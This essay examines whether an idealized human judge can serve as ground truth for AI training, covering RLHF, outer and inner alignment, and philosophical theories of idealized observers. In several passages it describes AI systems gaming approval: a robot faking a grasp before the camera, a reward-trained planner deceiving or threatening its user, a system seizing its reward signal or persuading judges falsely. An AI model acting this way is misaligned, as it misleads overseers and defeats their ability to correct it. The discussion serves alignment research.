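# Whether an Idealized Human Judge Is a Safe Ground Truth for Training AI

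## Training on human judgement, and what could be wrong with it

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. People say whether a system's output is good, or which of two outputs is better, and a training procedure then changes the system so that it produces more of what they preferred. The person or group giving these verdicts is the judge (some of the literature says "overseer"). Real judges are often hurried, badly informed or careless, and a good deal of research tries to correct this. If it succeeded completely, the result would be an idealized judge, meaning the judge as he or she would be with more time, better information, a calm mind or safety from manipulation. Many plans for training systems more capable than people rely on roughly this kind of verdict, even when they add many other procedures. They treat it as ground truth, the standard against which a training signal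 counts as right or wrong. Whether such a verdict deserves that role is a separate question from whether today's judges do their job well.

### From a verdict to a training signal

A training signal is the score, label or example that a procedure uses to adjust a system. Machine learning theory mostly takes this signal as given, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that in practice it has to come from somewhere. For some tasks a short program can produce it, by scoring a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For most real tasks no such program exists, so a person has to supply the signal, either by doing the task or by judging the system's attempt.

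A system can learn a task by imitating human demonstrations. To teach a car to drive, for example, an expert drives it while instruments record the sensor readings and the expert's actions, and a model learns to predict the actions from the readings. Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an essay from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's blog, uses this example to show the limits of imitation. A human driver needs hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so a faithful imitator adds the same pointless delay, however good its learning algorithm is. Most people also couldn't demonstrate some tasks at all, such as moving a many-jointed robot with an inhuman body.

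Judging is often easier than doing. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this fact to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred; an average comparison took them three to five seconds. From the answers the researchers fitted a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. The fitting rests on an assumption about how preferences arise. If R1 and R2 are the rewards the network assigns to two clips, each summed over the clip, then

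P(judge prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

The formula gives about 73% when R1 exceeds R2 by one unit, and about 95% when it exceeds R2 by three. The researchers adjusted the network until its predictions matched the recorded choices as closely as possible, allowing for a 10% chance that the judge had answered at random. They trained the robot by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which behaviour that scores higher becomes more frequent, and used the reward model to provide the scores. As the robot's behaviour changed, the judge compared new clips, and the researchers used those comparisons to refine the reward model.

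With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. About 900 were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that this took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip. In these experiments the judge gave feedback on less than one per cent of what the systems did, and the reward model had to predict what the judge would have preferred for the rest.

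Language models go through a version of the same procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading models of that time. A model that has already learned to continue text from the web produces pairs of answers, people choose between them, and a reward model learns to predict the choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Without the penalty, models often end up producing nonsense that still scores highly.

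That failure is an error in the reward model, since no human judge would approve of the nonsense, and new comparisons from the judge help to correct it. An idealized judge raises a different worry, that what the judge approves of may differ from what is good.

### Optimizing for approval

Training makes behaviour that scores well more likely, whether it scores well for good reasons or bad ones, and this doesn't require the system to want anything. OpenAI reported an early case in which researchers were training a simulated robot to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from a camera picture. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Even honest, careful judges could make this mistake, because the picture gave them too little sense of depth. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white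 lines to the scene to make depth visible.

Casper and colleagues argue that the reward model learns human approval rather than how desirable the behaviour really is. They divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, such as careless or biased raters, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would need a different method. The fundamental problems include that people judge difficult tasks badly even with perfect information and extended time, and that clever behaviour can mislead them. Idealizing the judge removes carelessness by definition, but it is much less clear that it removes the other problems.

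Asking the judge only which of two behaviours is better can also lose information about how much better it is. In an example from the same survey, the judge always rates behaviour A at 1. The judge rates behaviour B at 10 on 40% of occasions, but overlooks its merit on the other 60% and rates it at 0. A wins 60% of comparisons, so training favours it, even though the judge's own ratings of B average 4.

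Developers can rarely check human judgement against an independent standard. For their Atari players, Christiano and colleagues could use the game's own score to measure how much performance they lost by relying on people. They had no such standard for the backflip and could only show videos of the result. Casper and colleagues observe that developers usually lack one too, and evaluate the finished system by human approval, the same quantity they trained it on. If a mistake by the judge spoils the training, evaluators can then miss the damage because they make the same mistake.

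These problems get worse as AI systems become more capable. Christiano's essay on Arbital calls a technique scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems improve, without needing new insights. To be scalable, a procedure that trains on a judge's verdicts must stay correct when the system is far more capable than the judge. Training a system with a reward button that the user presses fails this test. A world-class party planner trained this way has to produce the plan that looks best to the user, which may not be the plan for the best party. It may also get more reward by deceiving or threatening the user than by planning parties.

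Christiano looks for such failures by imagining a system that always picks the output with the highest reward, and asking whether one would still be happy with the procedure. He guessed that ordinary progress would probably deal with the problem, but assumed an unfavourable course of events to find work worth doing in advance. The concern remains current. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (2025) makes the step-by-step construction of high-quality supervision signals central to aligning systems beyond human level.

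### Outer and inner alignment

A good training signal does not guarantee a good system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore evaluates training proposals on two questions. The first, outer alignment, is whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimize the training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether training would produce such a model.

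We can make the question about the objective exact by imagining perfect training. Let L be a loss, a score that training minimizes, and let l* be the lowest value that any model can reach. Then L is *outer aligned at optimum* when every model M with L(M) = l* is trying to do what we want. This must hold for every such model, because one well-behaved model is not enough if another reaches the same score by deceiving the judge. The models only have to be trying, so they may still make honest mistakes.

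How systems behave at the optimum of a training objective matters, even though no training run reaches it in practice. An objective can look fine merely because today's systems are too weak to find its flaws. Under Goodhart's law, measures that track a goal under light optimization tend to stop tracking it under heavy optimization. If even the systems with the best possible score are aligned, optimizing harder is less likely to end in that failure, though a system may still go wrong before reaching the optimum.

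Read strictly, the definition may exclude every objective. For any optimal model, we can describe another that gives the same answers but also breaks into the computer it runs on. A loss computed only from the answers is the same for both models, so both are optimal. One fix is to count every way the model affects the world as part of its output. This makes the definition workable, but whoever scores the output then has to judge all of those effects too.

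Inner alignment can fail even when every reward is correct, because a system can still learn to pursue the wrong goal competently. Casper and colleagues count this among the fundamental problems. Suppose an idealized judge scores every training episode correctly, and in every episode the right action is also the one that pleases the user. A system that learned only to please users would get a perfect score, and its wrong goal would show only when the right action was not the one that pleased the user.

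*Giving AIs safe motivations* splits the work in a similar way. Developers have to make an AI follow instructions on safe inputs, and then ensure that it also follows them on dangerous ones. For the first part, a key open question in the essay is whether scalable oversight is viable. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system's work. A sound judge would help with that part, but would leave open how the system behaves in situations unlike those in its training.

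Outer alignment is also easy to achieve if the system doesn't have to do anything. A machine that does nothing is quite safe, as Hubinger notes, but it is useless. Claims about a judge are interesting only for procedures that produce useful systems.

### From written goals to a judge

The obvious alternative to using a judge is to write the goal down. The best-known argument against doing so is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, and defining it through other human concepts only postpones the difficulty, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

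Simpler goals can lead to what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which the machine satisfies the goal as stated but in a way its programmers never intended. A reconstruction of the argument published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, uses his examples. A superintelligent machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each fix rules out one method, but the programmers cannot list the rest because human habits of thought keep many of them from coming to mind.

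Bostrom grants that a machine this clever would know what its programmers meant. But its goal is to make people smile, and knowing what the programmers meant gives it no reason to pursue that instead, except perhaps to avoid being switched off.

IEET mentions Richard Loosemore's complaint that this picture of AI assumes a style of design nobody has to adopt, which has some force now that developers build language models without writing a definition of happiness into them. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12*, objects that being smart is different from wanting something, and that the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection. His objection is a reason to doubt that machines would seize power out of ambition, but it does little to address the risk that a programmer states a goal badly, since Bostrom also holds that intelligence brings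 no particular goal with it.

Training on a judge's approval looks like a reply to Bostrom because the judge only has to recognise good behaviour, not define it. A sensible person would reject a plan to paralyse people's faces, for example. Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom as one source of the concern they hope to ease, and OpenAI presented their method as a step towards removing the need for people to write goal functions. In approval-direction, which Christiano proposed, a system chooses the actions its judge would rate most highly. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* suggests that the designers of such a system might not even need a theory of what it means to pursue a goal rationally.

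But approval is also a goal the designers have given the system, and the system can meet it in ways they didn't intend, which Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. In one of his examples, an AI meant to maximize its future reward signal takes control of the signal and holds it at its maximum. When the signal comes from a person, the corresponding shortcut is to control that person's responses.

Some designs limit this shortcut. The podcast AXRP (2025) discussed a scheme in which human approval of each step, given at the time, replaces reward from later outcomes. Tampering with a reward usually requires steps that bring reward only later, and under this scheme those steps bring none unless the judge approves of them when the system takes them. This gives real protection against plans the judge does not understand, but none against a step that wins approval by misleading the judge at the time.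 Bostrom asked whether the goal a programmer writes captures what people want, and the same question applies to the judge's approval when it replaces that goal.

### The argument for an idealized judge

Nobody expects a tired contractor's three-second choice to bear this weight. The hope is that a better judge could, and one can set it out as an argument:

1. A scalable training procedure needs a signal that stays right as the system's capability grows.
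2. What counts as aligned behaviour is rooted in what people would approve of under good conditions.
3. An idealized judge delivers that approval.
4. Optimizing a system for the judge's verdict does not spoil the verdict.

Therefore a procedure that trains on an idealized judge's verdicts is outer aligned, and remains so as the system becomes more capable.

Premise (4) is separate from (3), but it is easy to overlook because (3) seems to cover it. A judge may be right about every kind of behaviour people have encountered so far and still be wrong about behaviour that training has selected for its effect on the judge. Some proposals are meant to secure both premises through the design of the judging process, for instance by assembling the judge from many copies of a person who consult one another, or by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of the judge.

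Inconsistency counts against premise (3), because if a judge's answer changes with the wording of the question, training has no single approval to aim at. Persuasion counts against premise (4), because a system under pressure to win approval may find arguments that move the judge whether or not they are true. Instability under reflection counts against premise (2), because if a person's considered approval never settles, or depends on which arguments they happened to meet first, then "what people would approve of under good conditions" is not a definite standard. Opponents of premise (1) would instead ask less of the judge and look for ways to build useful systems without a signal that stays right at every level of capability.

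## What an idealized judge is

The argument for training on a judge's verdicts appeals to what people would approve of "under good conditions", and proposals differ widely on what those conditions are. Each proposal starts with a real person and changes what they know, how long they can think, their character, the surroundings they think in, or the number of people taking part. Philosophers described idealized judges long before anyone trained an AI system, usually to explain what is good for someone or what is morally right. The versions written for AI closely resemble theirs and have the same difficulties.

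### Informed selves and ideal observers

People often want things that would do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Loeb (1995) describes someone who wants to see a man hanged until learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. The better-informed wish seems to deserve more weight. John Stuart Mill turned this thought into a test. If someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one of them, leaving moral considerations aside, then that one is better for that person. Full-information accounts, which Sobel traces from Mill to many modern philosophers, extend the test to whole ways of living.

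Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, from a 1952 paper, holds that an act is right if a being of a certain kind would approve of it. This ideal observer is not an idealized version of any particular person. According to EPFL, Firth required the observer to know every nonmoral fact, perceive all of them vividly, have no stake in the outcome, stay dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise be normal. The required knowledge covers only nonmoral facts. If the observer also had to know what is right, the theory would be explaining rightness in terms of itself. Kawall notes that philosophers have read David Hume and Adam Smith as earlier ideal observer theorists, and that R. M. Hare gave a similar role to an "archangel".

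In 1986, Peter Railton idealized a particular person by improving only his understanding. In Railton's view, what is good for someone is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Railton is asking what the informed self would advise the actual self to want, not what the informed self would like to have.

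The fully rational self in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) also has full information, and has resolved the conflicts among its desires. Smith hoped that everyone who did this would end up with the same desires, but other philosophers deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists other proposed conditions. Richard Brandt required the person to have completed a "cognitive psychotherapy", Bernard Williams required faultless deliberation from the motives the person already has, and John McDowell required ideal virtue.

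Conditions on a judge's character can be uninformative. Suppose we say that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be moved to do it once she was moved by all her reasons. This is true, but it doesn't help us identify her reasons. According to the encyclopedia, critics make the same complaint about some appeals to virtue and rationality. Similarly, if an idealized judge of AI is defined only as someone who approves of the right behaviour, the judge's verdicts are correct by definition, but the definition doesn't help a developer find such a judge.

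### Versions written for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, applied a similar idea to the goals of a very powerful system in 2004. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense Fred wants B, and Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition. *Coherent extrapolated volition* makes much larger corrections, and makes them for humanity as a whole. It is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they agree. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the person who supposedly has it. One sentence could explain to Fred why he got box B, but a person might not understand a wish they would form only after a thousand years of further thought.

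Bostrom calls the general strategy *indirect normativity*. The designers specify a process for finding out what is good, rather than stating it themselves, and the AI follows the result. The strategy was a response to the problem with written goals, and Bostrom's main example was Yudkowsky's proposal.

In 2012 Christiano tried to define such a process mathematically. The designers would record a large amount of data about one person's brain and define a simulation of that person by favouring the simplest programs that fit the data. They would then describe a plain virtual world containing the simulated person and a computer of practically unlimited power. The person could think for as long as necessary, run copies of themselves, and use the computer to study any question. The person would finally write a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the AI's goal would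 be to maximize that function. Running the simulation would take far too much computation, so the AI would instead reason about what the simulation would produce, much as a mathematician can put bounds on a number that is too hard to calculate.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, proposed in 2018 to change the surroundings more than the person. He imagined detailed computer models of real people's brains, called emulations, living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. No powerful outsider could manipulate them, and they would not have to face strange situations before they were ready. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to the values this group reached after full reflection. Computing those values directly is impractical, so Wei Dai suggested giving the AI a hint that it could learn about them from actual people in the meantime. If those people later became corrupt,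 a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out the emulated group's values for itself.

In the discussion that followed, one participant pointed out that the emulated people judge better only because of their safe environment. Outside it, they are no better as judges than anyone else. They have the same weaknesses as the originals, and an inaccurate emulation might be worse.

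| Proposal | Information | Time | Character | Surroundings | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's observer | Every nonmoral fact | Not specified | Impartial, calm, consistent | Not specified | One, nobody in particular |
| Railton's adviser | Full and vivid | Not specified | The person's own, without errors of reasoning | Not specified | One, the person concerned |
| Smith's rational self | Full | Not specified | Desires that no longer conflict | Not specified | One, the person concerned |
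| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | More than we have | Faster thought | Closer to what we wish we were | A longer shared upbringing | Humanity |
| Christiano's simulated person | Whatever the computer can work out | Practically unlimited | Unchanged at the start | A plain virtual world | One, who may run copies |
| Wei Dai's emulated people | New experiences when they are ready | As much as they need | Unchanged at the start | Familiar, safe and supportive | A group |

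HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is a further idealization, in which a person answers questions with the help of copies who have the same help.

### Removing defects and adding powers

Some of these changes remove a defect, and others add a power that no human has had. Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol because he thinks the bottle holds gin. Correcting his belief would remove a defect, while giving him knowledge of every nonmoral fact, which Firth's observer has, would add a power. Several philosophers required less than the phrase "full information" suggests. As Sobel observes, Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

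The difference matters for training because developers can let a judge sleep, correct a misunderstanding or protect the judge from threats, and then see what the judge decides, but nobody can observe the verdict of a person who has thought for a million years. Sobel mentions a common complaint against full-information accounts, that we could never know much about what such a highly idealized person would want. An AI can therefore reason about a judge with added powers, as in Christiano's design, but no such judge is available to compare two answers. Any training signal has to come from real people, and someone then has to show that their verdicts are good evidence about the idealized ones.

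Giving the judge more powers can also bring back defects that milder changes had removed. Someone with a vast computer can examine far more arguments than anyone ever has, and some of them will be persuasive but wrong. Wei Dai's virtual environment keeps out manipulators, but it doesn't protect the emulated people from what they build or discover themselves.

### Whether one person can compare every life

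Knowing an option fully includes knowing what it would be like to live it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that this makes the full-information approach unworkable. In one of his examples, a person choosing between possible first kisses would need to know what each is like, but after the first, they can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

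Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument as a series of unattractive options. A judge who has not lived a certain life may lack knowledge that only living it provides. A judge who lives many lives in succession remembers the earlier ones, so the later ones differ from the lives of people without such memories. If the judge forgets each life before beginning the next, verdicts reached at different stages may contradict each other, and some further procedure has to combine them. Sobel thought that our limits hinder good judgement but also, in words that Murphy (1999) quotes, "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

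*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) begins with choices between a secular and a religious life, or between the arts and business. Whichever we choose, we become people who value some of what that life contains. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, explains why this is harder than choosing an ice cream flavor. Picking licorice over peach leaves our tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity means deciding whether to develop or stifle the sensibilities needed to appreciate those lives. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change character so easily that they would have no settled personality with which to prefer either.

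Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her argument counts only against an adviser with complete information. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, and nothing she says rules out a judge in those conditions. Gwern objects that Sobel's argument depends on the judge never making errors. If the judge can make mistakes, a rough comparison based on partial experience may be good enough, as it is in ordinary life. Sobel himself still held in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theory of well-being available.

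These replies help a theory of well-being more than they help a training procedure. A few wrongly ranked lives are tolerable in a theory, but training would reward a system for exploiting those mistakes. Consulting more people helps somewhat, because a group can include both people who have lived religious lives and people who have lived secular ones. But someone still has to weigh their reports against each other, and that person faces Rosati's problem again.

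### When idealizing changes the answer

A definition can also fail because the condition it imagines would change the thing it is meant to define. Shope (1978) called this the *conditional fallacy*. For example, someone who knows little about her own illness has a good reason to read about it. Her fully informed self has nothing left to learn, so if we define her reasons by what that self would do, we miss this one. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* recounts Sobel's warning about this, in which he calls the ordinary person A and the idealized version A+.

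In a much-discussed case, a squash player has just lost and is furious. If he were fully rational, he would shake the winner's hand. But in his current state he would hit the winner with his racket if he got close, so he should leave the court. The usual remedy is to treat the rational self as an adviser instead of an example to copy, and ask what that self would want the angry player to do. Southwood credits this "advice model" to Michael Smith, and Railton's definition has the same structure.

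Developers would have to word their questions to a judge just as carefully. If they ask a fully informed judge which of two answers he would rather receive, he has no use for an explanation of something he already knows. He would value the explanation if they asked which answer he would want his uninformed self to receive.

Careful wording doesn't remove every counterexample. In *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, Hyun looks for counterexamples to Kate Manne's theory, in which the idealization consists only of other people reasoning with the person about what to do. In such a counterexample, the person has a reason to act, but the idealized conversation would leave her unmoved by it. The difficulty therefore extends to judges without superhuman knowledge. By contrast, Tubert defends the advice model in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* and argues that it remains closely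 tied to the actual person's psychology.

Rosati doubts that this tie always holds. In an example from Norlin's review, a tactless woman keeps pointing out her friends' faults. Her adviser, an idealized version of herself, needs empathy to understand how this affects them. The woman herself has no empathy, and may not care what an empathetic version of her wants. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that personal ideals are part of a person's motivation, even when they conflict with the rest of it. This helps if the woman would like to be kinder, but otherwise she has no obvious reason to follow the adviser's wishes.

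Simulating the judge raises two more problems, both of which Christiano acknowledged in the discussion of Wei Dai's proposal. He credited one to Vladimir Slepnev, who noted that an idealized person might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. They might try to please or bargain with whoever is running the simulation instead of answering the question. Telling the judge the truth at the outset would remove the suspicion, but the judge would then know that a powerful AI will act on the answer, and would be strongly tempted to use the answer for something else.

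Wei Dai raised the other problem. If selfishness is among the values people would keep after reflection, an emulated judge may favour the emulated self over the original. The advice model specifies whose interests the judge should consider, but cannot make the judge care about them. Sobel had suggested in 1994 that an idealized self might despise the real one and wish it dead. Gwern dismissed this as anthropomorphism, which is fair if the idealized self is an abstract procedure for ranking lives, but the judges that Christiano and Wei Dai described are simulated human beings, who could feel contempt.

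### Judging from afar

Safe surroundings may also make a judge ignorant. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told Wei Dai that he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealized people reasoning about it from a comfortable distance. When Wei Dai asked for an example, Shah gave the writer Christopher Hitchens. In the account Shah quoted, Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation method until some people offered to waterboard him, after which he quickly changed his mind. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, since it would otherwise be useless for interrogation, but knowing this evidently affected him less than undergoing it.

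Shah added a more general argument. Machine learning systems tend to perform badly on inputs unlike their training data. Someone who had known only a safe environment would likewise be unfamiliar with real people's circumstances, so we should distrust that person's judgement about those circumstances.

Christiano replied that an idealized judge may choose to have the experience. If you believe an experience would improve your views, your idealized self can have it too, and has more freedom to do so because it isn't limited by cost or technology. Wei Dai similarly argued that idealized people can widen their experience once they have worked out how to do it safely, whereas real people have to deal with whatever happens to them. Shah conceded and took back his remark about trusting real people more. He had thought the safe environment was meant to keep judges away from experiences that might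 corrupt their values, when it was meant to let them have such experiences only when they were ready.

His concession solves only part of the problem. The judge still has to recognise in advance that an experience is worth having, which is hard for someone who has never had it. Shah himself noted that an idealized person might decline to be waterboarded even though the experience matters for deciding what should happen to real people. Sobel's point about first kisses also applies to a judge who accepts. Someone who volunteers for waterboarding in a safe place, knowing that it will stop on request, learns a good deal about it but not what it is like for a prisoner.

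## Whether the verdict defines what is right or only measures it

An engineer who judges that a bridge will hold can be wrong no matter how rested and well informed she is, because the bridge may still fall. Her verdict measures something that exists independently of it. When a man tastes two ice creams and says which he prefers, he might be lying or have mixed up the tubs, but otherwise nothing further could make his answer wrong.

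People who call a judge's verdict "ground truth" may mean that the verdict is good evidence about some further fact, or that what is good simply is what the judge would approve of. If the verdict is a measurement, someone has to show that better conditions make the judge more accurate. If it is a definition, the idealized judge cannot be inaccurate, and the argument depends on whether approval under those conditions is what makes behaviour good.

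### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, points out that we can ask the same question about any property, any attitude and any class of individuals. For a judge of AI, the question is whether the judge approves of the system's behaviour because it is good, or whether the behaviour is good because the judge approves. According to the encyclopedia entry *Euthyphro Dilemma*, philosophers have mostly used the question to discuss God and morality, but have recently applied it to response-dependent accounts of value, which explain value through people's responses. Firth's ideal observer and Railton's informed adviser are both part of such accounts.

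Pruss (2018), in *Generalizing the Euthyphro argument*, thinks Plato's *Euthyphro* leaves little doubt that the gods love pious acts because they are pious, since even Euthyphro knows this. He adds that little changes if we say the pious is what it is *appropriate* for the gods to love, because their love is appropriate because the acts are pious. For the same reason, if we define a judge as someone who approves of the right behaviour, the judge's approval cannot explain what makes that behaviour right.

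Under the simplest definition, something is wrong for you if you actually disapprove of it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that this would make everyone infallible and moral progress impossible. Idealizing leaves room for progress, because your present attitudes may differ from those you would have under better conditions, but it makes the idealized person infallible instead.

### Sorting the parts of one plan

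Suppose an AI system proposes a pension reform that would raise the retirement age from 65 to 68 and reduce future pensions for high earners. A judge has to approve or reject it, and her decision involves several smaller questions.

| Question about the reform | What could show the judge wrong | What her verdict does |
|---|---|---|
| Will the fund still be able to pay in 2050? | The accounts in 2050 | Measures |
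| How many builders will be too ill to work at 67? | Health records | Measures |
| Will voters still support the reform in ten years? | A poll in ten years | Measures |
| Will the pension be adequate? | Prices and household budgets, once someone has said what a pension should cover | Partly measures, partly defines |
| How much should younger workers give up to spare older ones? | Disputed | Defines, if any verdict does |

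The verdict on the question about voters is a measurement even though it concerns people's attitudes, because the judge is predicting what voters will think and may be wrong. The last question is the hardest to classify. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of human attitudes would call that verdict a measurement too.

A single verdict on the whole plan does not show these differences. If the judge rejects the plan, the training signal does not indicate whether she expects the fund to run out or thinks the plan is unfair to builders. A system that forecasts better than she does ought to be able to correct her about the fund. But if her approval defines fairness, the system can correct her about fairness only by correcting something else, such as a false belief about how long builders live.

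Much of the testing of human oversight uses questions whose answers don't depend on the judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check facts in AI outputs. Choosing between the AI's rating and the human's according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks and reports a much weaker result. Combining human and AI judgements raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone, and people were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items. Those items can be counted only because something other than the raters' approval settles who is right. If people have this little to add on such questions, the case for using a human verdict as the ground truth in training rests more heavily on questions of value.

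### The claim that people are right by definition

Jain and Bridgers (2024), of Google DeepMind, made that case in a blog post with two colleagues, under the same title as the later paper. They expected AI systems to become quite good at predicting what aligned behaviour would be in unfamiliar situations, but thought people would still have to confirm the predictions, partly because human values keep changing. They wrote that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than anything else, including AI, on questions about those values.

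A commenter objected that this assumption is convenient for easy problems but fails on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, so someone has to interpret the answers before they can guide a decision. People also sometimes give an answer about a case and then, when asked, deny that it is a good guide, perhaps preferring the result of some process that isn't human at all. If people were always right about their values, both the answer and the denial would have to be true.

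Bridgers replied for the authors by separating two kinds of accuracy. Empirically, people can be wrong about their values because they are rushed, lack expertise or have poor incentives. By definition, a human value is one that humans hold, and an action that no human would endorse even under the best conditions does not align with human values. She conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and that the authors could have written that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values", even if the information is hard to obtain.

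The commenter accepted the new wording, which claims much less. A patient is the source of information about her own pain, but a doctor may still have to interpret her answers. The endorsement condition is weak too, since among eight billion people somebody will endorse almost anything. It rules out actions that nobody would accept, but doesn't settle which of the others are right when people disagree. The phrase "best conditions" again requires choosing an idealization, which was already a problem.

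The two sides still disagreed about what to do. Bridgers wanted to improve the human input. For example, carefully selected people could discuss a series of questions, and an AI could use their discussion to draft a constitution, a written set of principles for its own behaviour. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI could object when their criticisms contradicted each other. The commenter preferred to have the AI learn an account of human values that allows for people's inconsistency. He also argued that a good enough AI could predict what the committee would say, so the meeting would be unnecessary. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting people. Her question matters even if the committee's verdict defines the right constitution, because the AI's forecast would still only measure that verdict and could be wrong.

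### How a value could be mistaken

Wei Dai, who proposed the virtual environment of emulated people, has suggested that human values may fail on unusual inputs much as image classifiers do. A commenter found this puzzling. A classifier that labels a picture of a cat as a dog is wrong because the picture shows a cat, but the commenter didn't see how a value system could differ from the ground truth when, for the purposes of alignment, it is the ground truth. Human values might fail to match an objective morality, the commenter added, but then developers should align AI with that morality instead.

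Wei Dai answered, without claiming to have a formal account, that people's values probably make sense only in a small range of possible situations and behave more or less at random outside it. It seemed wrong to him to treat that random behaviour as someone's real values. The commenter replied that every basic value is arbitrary, in the sense that no further value justifies it. He expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and if an argument later moved him, it would probably have changed his beliefs about the situations and not his values. Wei Dai agreed that our values apply to our mental picture of a situation, and that we may fail to form a picture when the situation is too strange. But he still thought some values were more arbitrary than others. In his view, people have less reason to follow a value they hold because a cosmic ray struck their brain than one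 they learned as a child about familiar situations.

To say that a value judgement is mistaken, we need a standard it fails to meet. That standard could be the person's own later judgement. If the judge approves the pension reform on Monday and rejects it on Friday after meeting some of the builders, we can say she was wrong on Monday. But if she changes her mind because she is exhausted, Friday's verdict is probably the worse one. The standard therefore has to be her judgement after changes that improve it.

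Philosophers have explored this idea for quasi-realism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes but that we can still speak sensibly of moral truth and error. Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, describes Simon Blackburn's standard approach. When I say that I hold a moral belief but might be mistaken, I am worrying that some improving change would lead me to abandon it. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this explains many ordinary worries about error, but argues that it fails for fundamental errors, which would survive every improving change. Suppose Ana thinks the reform is fair, Bea thinks it unfair, and no improvement would change either's mind. Each can call the other wrong, but neither can make sense of the thought that she might be wrong herself. Egan concludes that this refutes quasi-realism, which Ridge disputes. Like Ana, an idealized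 judge whose approval defines what is good cannot make sense of the thought that it might be wrong, and nobody else can call it wrong either.

Conflict between intuition and explicit reasoning is a different standard, and using it doesn't require waiting. If the reform feels unfair to the judge but she can find no fault in the argument for it, she must revise at least one of the two. In the discussion with Wei Dai, another participant hoped that explicit reasoning would alert people when their quick reactions had gone wrong. Wei Dai thought this would often work, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. People can also be so confident in one that they override the other. Even a judge who notices the conflict may not know which side to trust, so this standard can be used to detect some errors but not to work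 out how to correct them.

We can also hold people to their own idea of good deliberation. Christiano, in the same discussion, described people as behaving badly on some inputs "from the perspective of our endorsed idealizations". A judge who believes she should hear both sides, but approves the reform after hearing only one, has made a mistake by her own standard, even if hearing the other side wouldn't have changed her verdict. This standard is useful to developers because they can ask judges in advance how they want to decide, and then check whether the judges decided that way. But under this standard, someone who follows a poor idea of good deliberation makes no mistake. Wei Dai described people who are sure they need no further moral development and tell their AI to block any message that might change their values. He thought this was probably an error, but these people are following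 their own standard.

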